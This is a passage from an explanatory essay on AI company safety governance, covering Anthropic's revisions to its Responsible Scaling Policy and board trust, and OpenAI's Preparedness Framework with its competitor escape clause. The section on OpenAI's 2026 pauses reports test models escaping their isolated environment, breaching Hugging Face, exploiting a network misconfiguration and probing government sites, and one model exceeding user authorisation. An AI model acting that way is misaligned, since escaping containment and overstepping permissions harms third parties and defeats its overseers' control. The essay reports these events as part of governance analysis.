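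Independent reviewers would help with that. Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside review, but requires it only when a report covers "highly capable" models and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and they publish their comments. Karnofsky says that the requirement is narrow because there is a lack of established organisations that do such work, and that Anthropic was already trying out reviews voluntarily.

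### Who has to agree

| Version | Who changes the policy | When the new text becomes public | What rivals' conduct can excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | The board approves, after consulting the trust | Before the change takes effect | A substantial loosening, in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves, in consultation with the trust | Before the change takes effect | Lower safeguards, if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
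| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | As in 2.2 | On or before the day it takes effect | Going ahead despite high risk, if the board and the trust approve the Risk Report |

The policy's contents changed a great deal, but the procedure for amending it barely changed. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, helps propose changes, and the board makes the final decision. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the board, must be consulted on amendments but has no right to block them, so Anthropic alone decides whether to release itself from a commitment.

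Anthropic removed the pause commitment through its ordinary power to amend the policy, which has none of the conditions attached to the policy's escape clause. Version 3.0 took effect the day Anthropic announced it, so most outsiders learned of the change when it was already in force. Anthropic also has a channel for staff to report violations and an annual outside check on whether it follows its procedures, but neither applied, because amending the policy does not breach it.

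Karnofsky denies that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes. He began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work, which is some evidence that the policy was hard to change within the company. But he also wants the next revision to be somewhat easier, and Anthropic amended the policy four more times by 8 July.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the trust more power in some cases. Normally the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and tell the board and the trust afterwards. But the board and the trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, which is the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would only have consulted the trust before lowering its safeguards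 on such grounds.

In version 3.0, the trust had only a consultative role in choosing outside reviewers. On 29 April 2026, with version 3.2, Anthropic gave it the power to approve reviewers and to request a review itself, and the right to regular briefings. Anthropic gave up some of its own discretion through this change, which it made under the same amendment rule it had used to remove the pause commitment.

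Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, requires the trust's approval when marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on what the policy means. So one of the two people who would otherwise approve a Risk Report may decide whether the trust's approval is needed. Risk Reports do not accompany every release, and it is unclear how the trust's approval would apply to a model that Anthropic releases between reports. Outside reviewers have 30 days to comment, so their comments may come too late to inform the board and the trust.

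The board can also amend the trust's new rights. It only has to consult the trust before deleting the clause that requires the trust's approval, which is the same gap as in Article 79 of the German constitution.

### Delays that depend on competitors

The new policy still includes two promises to delay a model, both in Appendix A and both dependent on what Anthropic's competitors are doing. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which are broadly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or that are dramatically accelerating AI progress.

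If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts only as long as Anthropic thinks it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor has a particular safeguard that Anthropic lacks, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, provided the cost is comparable, but does not promise to delay.

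Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are all about to build highly capable models. Two of the rivals have excellent safeguards and the third has almost none. Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead, and not all its competitors are careful, so it has not promised any delay. If the careless company dropped out, Anthropic would have to match the other two companies' safeguards before going ahead. If the third company stayed in but Anthropic could not find out how good its safeguards were, Anthropic would again have promised no delay, because both promises require positive evidence. Companies keep much of this information secret, so this may be the usual situation.

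Karnofsky defends this choice because he thinks a promise to pause unless there is proof that rivals are behaving well could commit Anthropic to something very damaging that nobody considers a good idea. He describes Appendix A as a signal of intentions rather than a serious attempt to solve the coordination problem, and thinks its benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small. The appendix gives rivals some reason to show that they are being careful, if they believe Anthropic would respond.

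The promised delays depend on the definition of "highly capable", which Anthropic has revised twice. In version 3.0, the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.1, on 2 April, clarified that this meant progress in AI's overall abilities, not the productivity of researchers. Version 3.4 narrowed the definition again. This part of the test is now not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI doing the research. Anthropic says it wants to catch the beginning of runaway self-improvement, which has been hard to define. The distinction is reasonable, but it also means that AI could take over a large share of the company's research without triggering any of the promised delays, as long as overall progress did not accelerate.

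Version 3.0 had already removed a lower threshold, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have obliged the company to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the removal, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. The removal ended Anthropic's obligation to write the case, but the public lost less information than the timing suggests, because the company had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for all its later frontier models.

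### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He says he always thought of the original policy as a first attempt, and would have argued for something far less ambitious had he known how hard it would be to revise. In his account, the policies were meant to make companies work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He argues that none of these aims requires an ironclad promise, and that a voluntary pause by one company was never a core goal.

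His most interesting argument is that the pause commitment gave Anthropic an incentive to judge its models and safeguards too favorably. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the required safeguards ready by then except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same. The staff who assessed the models knew that declaring one over the threshold could do the company extreme damage. He felt enormous pressure to find that a model was not over the threshold, or that the safeguards were on track, although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

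This is a weakness of if-then commitments at any company that tests its own models, because the company that interprets the test also suffers from a bad result. Anthropic relieved the pressure to read results favorably by removing the commitment to pause. It could also have given the decision to someone with less to lose. Outside review partly does this, but so far Anthropic is required to use it only in rare cases. The timing also matches what the theory of time inconsistency would predict. Anthropic kept the promise when that meant building filters and tightening security, and withdrew it when keeping it might have meant years without a new frontier model.

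Karnofsky thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little. Some competitors would treat it as an opportunity, and he expects the public would see it as a false alarm because the evidence of danger is ambiguous. He does not rule out that a unilateral pause might someday be right, but he has very low confidence that anyone can specify the circumstances in advance.

The critics mostly concede that the written policy allowed the change, but they object to what Anthropic's staff had told people. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, collected much of the dispute in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on 1 April 2026. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models against state-backed hackers. Habryka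 says they told him this when he challenged them about an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI abilities. Habryka exempts Karnofsky, whose statements to him he describes as consistent throughout.

Habryka relies on his own recollection of private conversations, but some of the record is public. A critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the pause commitment and accused the critic of not having read it. Hubinger also thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether it would, and the probability had fallen to about 0% by the time Mowshowitz wrote.

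Hubinger has since said that he was defending only the claim that the policy drew clear lines, and that he never said Anthropic would not move them. He also says that the theory behind such policies always depended on governments turning them into regulation. He now considers that extremely unlikely and says people should put less weight on the theory as a result. Other early supporters also had regulation in mind. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that voluntary action is not enough and that these policies should make effective regulation easier. But this was a theory about where the policies would lead, and the first version of Anthropic's policy did not make the pause depend on new laws.

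It is harder to establish how far people relied on the promise. Mowshowitz says that people did rely on it and that Anthropic benefited from their trust. Karnofsky has answered that he has seen few concrete examples of who promised what, and who made important decisions because of it. He does accept that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself irrevocably, and that the company was responsible for this. That seems right, given that Anthropic had written of "binding constraints" and promised to prepare its finances for a pause.

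The two sides disagree less about what Anthropic should do now than their language suggests. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. He wants Anthropic to stop scaling, but not because of a promise it should never have made, though he still wants the company held to account for breaking it. Mowshowitz likewise thinks it more honest to withdraw a promise openly, well before it comes due, than to drop it quietly just before a release. Karnofsky would prefer that people judge each revision on its merits, with no presumption against loosening. Anthropic can't reasonably ask for that much, because if a company can weaken a promise without hurting its reputation, outsiders can learn from the promise only what the company currently intends.

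### Outside assessments and releases since

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had a rather negative view of version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They compare three options that Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, but in its own view it would then have lost the ability to do useful safety research at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, but this would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they think was best. They also value the roadmap and the Risk Reports, especially for what they disclose about models that Anthropic uses only internally.

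They still think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, because it would have required a sacrifice. A Risk Report in which Anthropic acknowledged high risk but defended the release would not have the same effect. This worries them less than it worries others, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. But by that reasoning, losing the promise matters less only because it was never very credible.

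They suggest modest changes that would be easy to adopt. Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or spending on its roadmap goals, or require the board to approve models above a certain level of ability. They also point out that if the problem is collective action, then by Anthropic's own reasoning, it should push harder for regulation than it has. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

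Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic has delayed any release under the new policy. Its log of updates up to May 2026 and its changelog up to July mention no delay, but neither records release decisions, and a company can postpone a model without telling anyone. The promises in Appendix A could not have caused a delay at the start, because Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached even the old, lower research threshold. In version 3.1, Anthropic stated more clearly that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. A delay on that basis would be some evidence of the company's priorities at the time, but it would not show that the policy had constrained the company.

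Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to release its models almost regardless of which safeguards are ready, short of an obvious disaster. He has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if the company ever takes a long pause that significantly hurts it.

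## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its clause about competitors

OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models more than once in 2026. Under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive makes nearly every such decision, so the policy itself may not be why the work stopped. The policy also contains an escape clause that can apply if a competitor acts carelessly.

### Two thresholds and one decision-maker

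OpenAI called the first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a living document. Version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Each of the three areas has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until its safeguards are good enough. A model is Critical if it creates a danger with no real precedent, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical computer systems without human help.

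The framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had specified none, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI itself therefore writes the standard that ends the halt. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical essay on version 2, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical models and judged that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

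The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The CEO can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's safety committee can review decisions, which stand unless the board reverses them.

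Changes to the framework go through the same process, so OpenAI's CEO can approve them, whereas at Anthropic the board has to. In Version 2, OpenAI does not promise to publish changes before they take effect.

### What a rival's lapse permits

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement of version 2, put the escape clause in one sentence. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. The framework's wording is a little broader, since it also covers a rival that develops such a system without releasing it. OpenAI may then lower its safeguards in the area concerned, on four conditions:

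- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI judges whether all four conditions are met. Outsiders could see whether it had made a public acknowledgement and could examine any evidence it shared about the rival, but nobody outside the company has to agree. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause a day after the framework came out.

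OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it weighs, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The clause's four conditions do not apply to that judgement. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it may redact or summarise it. OpenAI could therefore adopt a weaker standard through an ordinary decision, and readers might never learn how much a rival's conduct had contributed.

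With an escape clause of this kind, the developer renegotiates its promise with itself in advance. The case for the clause is that a developer in a race would break a promise without exits anyway. Take again a developer that would lose $200m in reputation by breaking its word. Suppose that keeping a promised delay costs it $150m in normal times but $600m once a rival has released a similar model. With or without the clause, it would delay in normal times but not after the rival's release. The clause saves it most of the $200m and keeps its other promises believable. A company with this exit may also be willing to promise more.

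In the middle of the range, the clause leads the developer to abandon a promise it would otherwise have kept. If the delay would cost $180m in the race, the developer without a clause keeps its promise, because breaking it would cost more, while the developer with a clause goes ahead. The clause doesn't reduce safety where the developer would have broken its promise anyway.

The clause also links the developers' promises to one another. Suppose a careless company releases a model that carries a 5% yearly chance of a catastrophe. Five other developers have clauses like OpenAI's, and each would add 0.4 percentage points by relaxing its safeguards. Each can argue, fairly reasonably, that 0.4 points is not a meaningful increase when the world already faces 5%, but together they would add about two points. OpenAI must still stay more protective than the rival, but that requires very little if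 the rival has almost no safeguards.

The demand for rigorous confirmation may be the strictest part of the clause. Companies rarely let competitors inspect their safeguards, and a developer that cannot find out what a rival is doing cannot properly invoke the clause. Under Appendix A of Anthropic's policy, by contrast, Anthropic is free to go ahead if it does not know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI's version is better in this respect, as long as OpenAI takes the word "rigorously" seriously.

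### A model of promises in a race

The usual defence of conditional promises is that restraint by one company is pointless if others race ahead. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this situation mathematically as two developers racing towards a large prize. In every round, each chooses to be safe or unsafe. Being safe costs a little money and, more importantly, slows the developer down. If an unsafe developer wins, there is some chance that a disaster wipes out everything it has gained.

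The table uses their formulas and one of their sets of parameter values, in which an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and the chance of disaster is 50%. The numbers are average gains per round.

| First developer | Second developer | First developer's gain | Second developer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 51 | 51 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 76.2 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 38.5 | 38.5 |

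Both developers do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe. But each gains by being unsafe whatever the other does, so both choose to be unsafe and end up with 38.5 instead of 51. According to Han and colleagues' formulas, individual and shared interests conflict at these speeds when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers who copy what works for others settle on safety without help. Below it, the two gain more if both are unsafe, so a rule that punished all risk-taking would make them worse off.

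In the next version of the model, the two developers can make a pact before the race, which takes effect only if both agree. If a developer signs and then cheats, the other developer or an outside institution can slow it down. A developer that refuses to sign can take risks without punishment. Under some strategies, a developer acts safely if the other has signed too, and unsafely otherwise. Under others, a developer signs and then ignores the pact.

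Han and colleagues found that pacts backed by sanctions led to good outcomes across all the short races they considered. Where interests conflict, these pacts produced more safety than punishment alone, and where risk was low, they left developers free to move fast. Sanctions can remove the speed advantage of cheating. In one scenario, a developer punished for cheating slows from 1.5 to 0.5, while the developer that punishes it slows only from 1 to 0.7 and is now the faster of the two.

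This gives OpenAI's clause less support than it might seem to. Like the conditional strategies, the clause lets a developer relax when its rival is not playing safe. But in the model, a cheat has broken a pact that it signed, and it is punished. A company that ignores OpenAI's standards has usually signed nothing with OpenAI, and the only consequence is that OpenAI becomes less careful too. In another version of the model, the conditional players stayed safe even without a pact, and the safety outcomes were similar, so the good results do not seem to depend on the right to relax.

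The model also defines a good outcome narrowly. In a disaster, the developer that took the risk loses its winnings, and nobody else is harmed. When Han and colleagues classify unsafe development as collectively preferable, they mean preferable for the companies in the race. That is a serious omission for a framework about thousands of deaths, and counting the harm to others would make many races in the "low-risk" range look much worse. The model also assumes that developers can see who signed and who cheated, which real developers often can't.

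### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then resumed them in stages.

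On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. New monitoring was using about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than the existing Preparedness Framework and would revise the framework.

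OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Nine days later OpenAI had reason to pause on its own. A research model still in training exploited a misconfigured part of the network and gained limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) adds that the model reached a public chatbot service.

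OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Most outsiders heard about the pause when it was about half over. On 26 September, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that it would resume "only when we are confident" that it had added safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

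OpenAI also held back a finished model that month, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model fell short on staying within what users had authorised, CBS News reported. The framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, which do not include this failing, but it does call for safeguards against misbehaving models once their hacking ability is High.

### Whether anything required them

The case that OpenAI was obliged to stop is strongest for August. If Astra was Critical, version 2 required OpenAI to stop developing it until the company had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI said only that Astra "may" be Critical. It said it had paused because it wanted to take the time to meet its own standards, and it did not cite a duty to stop.

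OpenAI's actions also fit the rule poorly. The two-week pause covered its latest models intended for deployment, rather than Astra in particular, and some work on Astra continued under the strictest new controls. OpenAI gave no dates for the pause, so it may have begun before the finding of 7 August. The framework did have an effect, since that finding led OpenAI to monitor every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI might also argue that the new controls amounted to the missing Critical standard, which would have ended any duty to halt as soon as the company wrote them down.

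Version 2 is fairly clear about September. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it has promised to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but not to stop training. The monitoring procedure that OpenAI described in August goes further. If staff cannot rule out a real breach within 30 minutes of a serious alert, they are expected to pause the activity concerned. That might well have required them to stop one run, but not to stop training all the strongest models for 11 days. According to OpenAI's incident report, quoted by IANS, the company decided on the pause after an assumption in its safety case had failed.

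In May, OpenAI (2026) also introduced a separate document for regulators, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. The framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only in some cases where a model might get around oversight, so it is a doubtful basis for a general halt to training.

On 9 September, however, OpenAI wrote that it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, as it had done before and was required to do. But that obligation depends on a finding that the risk is unacceptable, and under version 2 the CEO makes that finding. Most plausibly, management chose the September pause and probably the August one, although the Critical threshold may have pushed it towards the August pause.

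That is a reason to hesitate before judging a developer's caution by how strictly its policy binds it. Anthropic had promised more explicitly to pause, but it removed the promise before it had ever required a pause. OpenAI paused alone and without a clear obligation to do so. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, says that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost" and that the company increasingly has to make such decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards. A company that thought it should pause only if others in its position did would have had an excuse to continue.

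Still, 11 days is short, and OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop. Its models had already broken into another company, and lawmakers were pressing the industry to slow down. Continuing to train a model that had just escaped its network controls could have led to another incident like the one at Hugging Face. The pauses are decent evidence that OpenAI will stop for days or weeks after an alarming incident, but much weaker evidence that it would delay for a year with no incident and a rival about to take its customers.

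### Rules written after the event

On 28 September, midway through the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear industries rely on them. OpenAI wrote that such documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still developing a framework to codify the practice.

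By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safety cases and a required review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. Training environments for frontier models no longer have live internet access, and a central control can cut off further output from a run within 35 seconds of an order to stop. These rules should make a repeat of September less likely. The required reviews also give cautious staff a set point to object, whereas before they might have had to persuade management to interrupt a run. But OpenAI still describes a pause as something it does when it needs more time, so the decision to pause remains where version 2 had put it.

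Outside organisations will see more of OpenAI's work than they did before. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI agreed, also in November, to give four organisations, including METR, deep access to its models and internal systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI linked the agreement to an accord with the White House in which it had accepted independent assessments. The assessors can investigate and report their findings, but ITPro does not describe any power to stop a run.

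## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and share classes

Anthropic's board makes the final decision on its safety policy, so the strength of the policy depends partly on who chooses the directors. Since 2023, a trust with no financial stake in the company has had the right to choose some of them. When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, it gave seven of its founders a special share that lets them outvote all other shareholders combined on most questions.

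### What Delaware asks of a public benefit corporation

When the directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell it, they have to get shareholders the best price they reasonably can. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, cited Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public square, his offer was so generous that refusing it would have breached their duties.

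Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have more freedom than those of an ordinary corporation. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes this benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

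Delaware law does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest. Their decision is safe from challenge if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and chose something a person of sound judgement could approve. If Anthropic's board held a model back for six months because of worrying test results, giving up $10bn in revenue, a court would very probably let the decision stand. It would probably also let the board release the model despite those results, as long as the board had a sensible reason. The law therefore protects directors who choose a costly delay but rarely requires them to do so.

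Only shareholders can sue over the balance. Together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2m if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the listing, 2% of Anthropic would be worth about $30bn, so the listing cut the threshold from roughly that amount to $2m. A safety charity could afford that much stock, but it would still face the test above, which is forgiving to directors. Most shareholders who sue a company want more profit. Directors owe members of the public no duty on the basis of their interest in the public benefit, so somebody whom a dangerous model might harm cannot sue to enforce the balance.

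A company can give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Until 2020, Delaware required the votes of two-thirds of the shares to do this. Now the board proposes the change and a majority of the voting shares must approve it, as with most charter amendments, unless the company's charter requires a larger vote.

Musk's AI company, xAI, dropped its benefit corporation status without a public announcement. It began in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which has a similar law, and had ended that status by May 2024. CNBC reported the change, from state records, only in August 2025. When xAI made the change, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission. He controlled xAI, so he didn't need any independent party's agreement.

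A company can instead keep the status and rewrite its purpose. Willison (2026) examined copies of Anthropic's charters and found that the first, from 2021, referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. The amendment looks harmless, and if anything the newer wording suits a safety-minded company better. Neither version mentions tests, safeguards or pauses, so a director could sincerely argue that almost any release served either purpose.

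### A trust that elects directors

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust because the law leaves directors so much discretion. It wanted them to have reasons to take the public purpose seriously when a decision would have consequences far beyond the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls these moments "key junctures". The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove some directors but pays no dividends.

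The trust has five trustees. Anthropic picked the first group, and the trustees now elect their successors to one-year terms in consultation with the company. Trustees may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company cannot appoint friendlier trustees, nor can it buy their consent the way a borrower can pay a lender to waive a veto.

It is harder to say who could make the trustees do their job. Most trusts exist for the benefit of particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. This one is a "purpose trust", whose trustees serve a purpose instead, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust's agreement allows Anthropic, and groups of shareholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough, to enforce its terms. Members of the public cannot enforce them, although the trust is supposed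 to protect their interests.

The trust was to gain power in stages, electing one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. It also had a right to advance notice of certain important decisions. It cannot run the company or dismiss anyone. An Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove the CEO even once it had all its seats.

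The trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's CEO itself, but the board can, and a trust that had elected a majority of the board could look for directors willing to do it. After OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same could happen there. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap she thought it could. Anthropic's directors have duties to shareholders that OpenAI's did not, so they would probably be slower to act, but Hadfield seems right that nothing in the structure rules out a similar firing.

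The rule against financial interests applies to the trustees but not to the directors they elect. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the holdings of three of these directors. Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, has 176,050 shares. Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, have 9,410 each, and a charitable fund that Hastings set up was interested in buying up to $300m more. These are small stakes in a company of Anthropic's size, and directors usually own some stock. Still, unlike the trustees, these directors lose money if the share price falls.

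The trust's expertise in AI safety is also in question. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, was one of the first trustees but left in April 2024 for a government post. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. When the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee, Anthropic said the trust's make-up reflected the effects AI would have on health, international security and society. A trustee can choose a good director without knowing how to test a model. But Narasimhan and Liddell, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, have no background in AI safety, so on technical questions they will depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff tell them.

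### The supermajority clause and the slow appointments

Anthropic disclosed from the start that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It called these provisions a "failsafe" and justified them on the grounds that the trust was experimental. The required majority would rise as the trust gained seats, since by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher. Anthropic did not say how large the majorities were.

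Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, argued in 2024 that the trust might therefore be powerless. Amazon and Google had invested billions in Anthropic, and if they held enough votes, they might need only a few allies to get rid of the trust. An activist investor might also buy enough shares to reach the threshold, replace the management with people more focused on profit, and sell after the share price rose.

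In June 2024 Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported that the voting thresholds were the only moderately important news in it. The highest were 85% of the voting stock and 75% of the board. On a board of five, 75% means four directors, so once the trust had elected three, at least two of them would have had to agree to weaken the trust. Stein-Perlman took the absence of anything worse as a "small positive update", but said all his concerns still stood in some form. Anthropic had not published the trust's own agreement, which was also part of the arrangement.

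Israel told Time that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares and would not count towards a supermajority. This removed the most obvious threat to the trust, but it also gave the founders, staff and venture investors a larger share of the vote, so the people closest to the company needed fewer outside votes to reach 85%.

The trust was also slow to use the power it had. It elected Jay Kreps, a software executive, in May 2024 and Hastings a year later. Under the charter it could have chosen a majority of the board from late 2024, but its directors became a majority only on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Narasimhan. Seven weeks earlier, while the trust still lacked that majority, the board had made its most important amendment to the safety policy by removing the pause commitment. The trustees might well have picked directors who supported that change, and there is no public sign that Kreps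 or Hastings opposed it.

The majority lasted about five weeks. Kreps left on 22 May, leaving three directors whom the trust had elected and three whom shareholders had.

### The structure at the listing

Anthropic went public with five classes of share.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
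| T | The trust, with one share | Elects and removes Class T directors | None |
| F | A company belonging to seven founders, with one share | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On certain limited matters only | None |

Special shares are common in founder-led companies. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) also likens Anthropic's shares to those of the New York Times, where one family's shares elect most of the board. Anthropic is unusual in that two different groups hold special powers.

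Anthropic says in its prospectus that Class T directors will be a majority of its seven-seat board, but Boston 25 News reports that the trust elects only three directors by itself. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders' share decides those elections. The trust nominates the seventh director, but can neither appoint nor remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Listed companies normally need independent directors on that committee. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

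The seventh director could therefore decide any question on which the other six split evenly. The seat was probably empty at the listing, since the directors' holdings reported in Financial Express cover only six people, even though they include one with no shares. An empty seat helps protect the safety policy because, with three directors on each side, the founders' side cannot amend it unless at least one of the trust's directors agrees. The trust can keep the seat empty by not nominating anyone. But the trust's side also cannot pass anything on its own, such as a stricter policy or the dismissal of a CEO.

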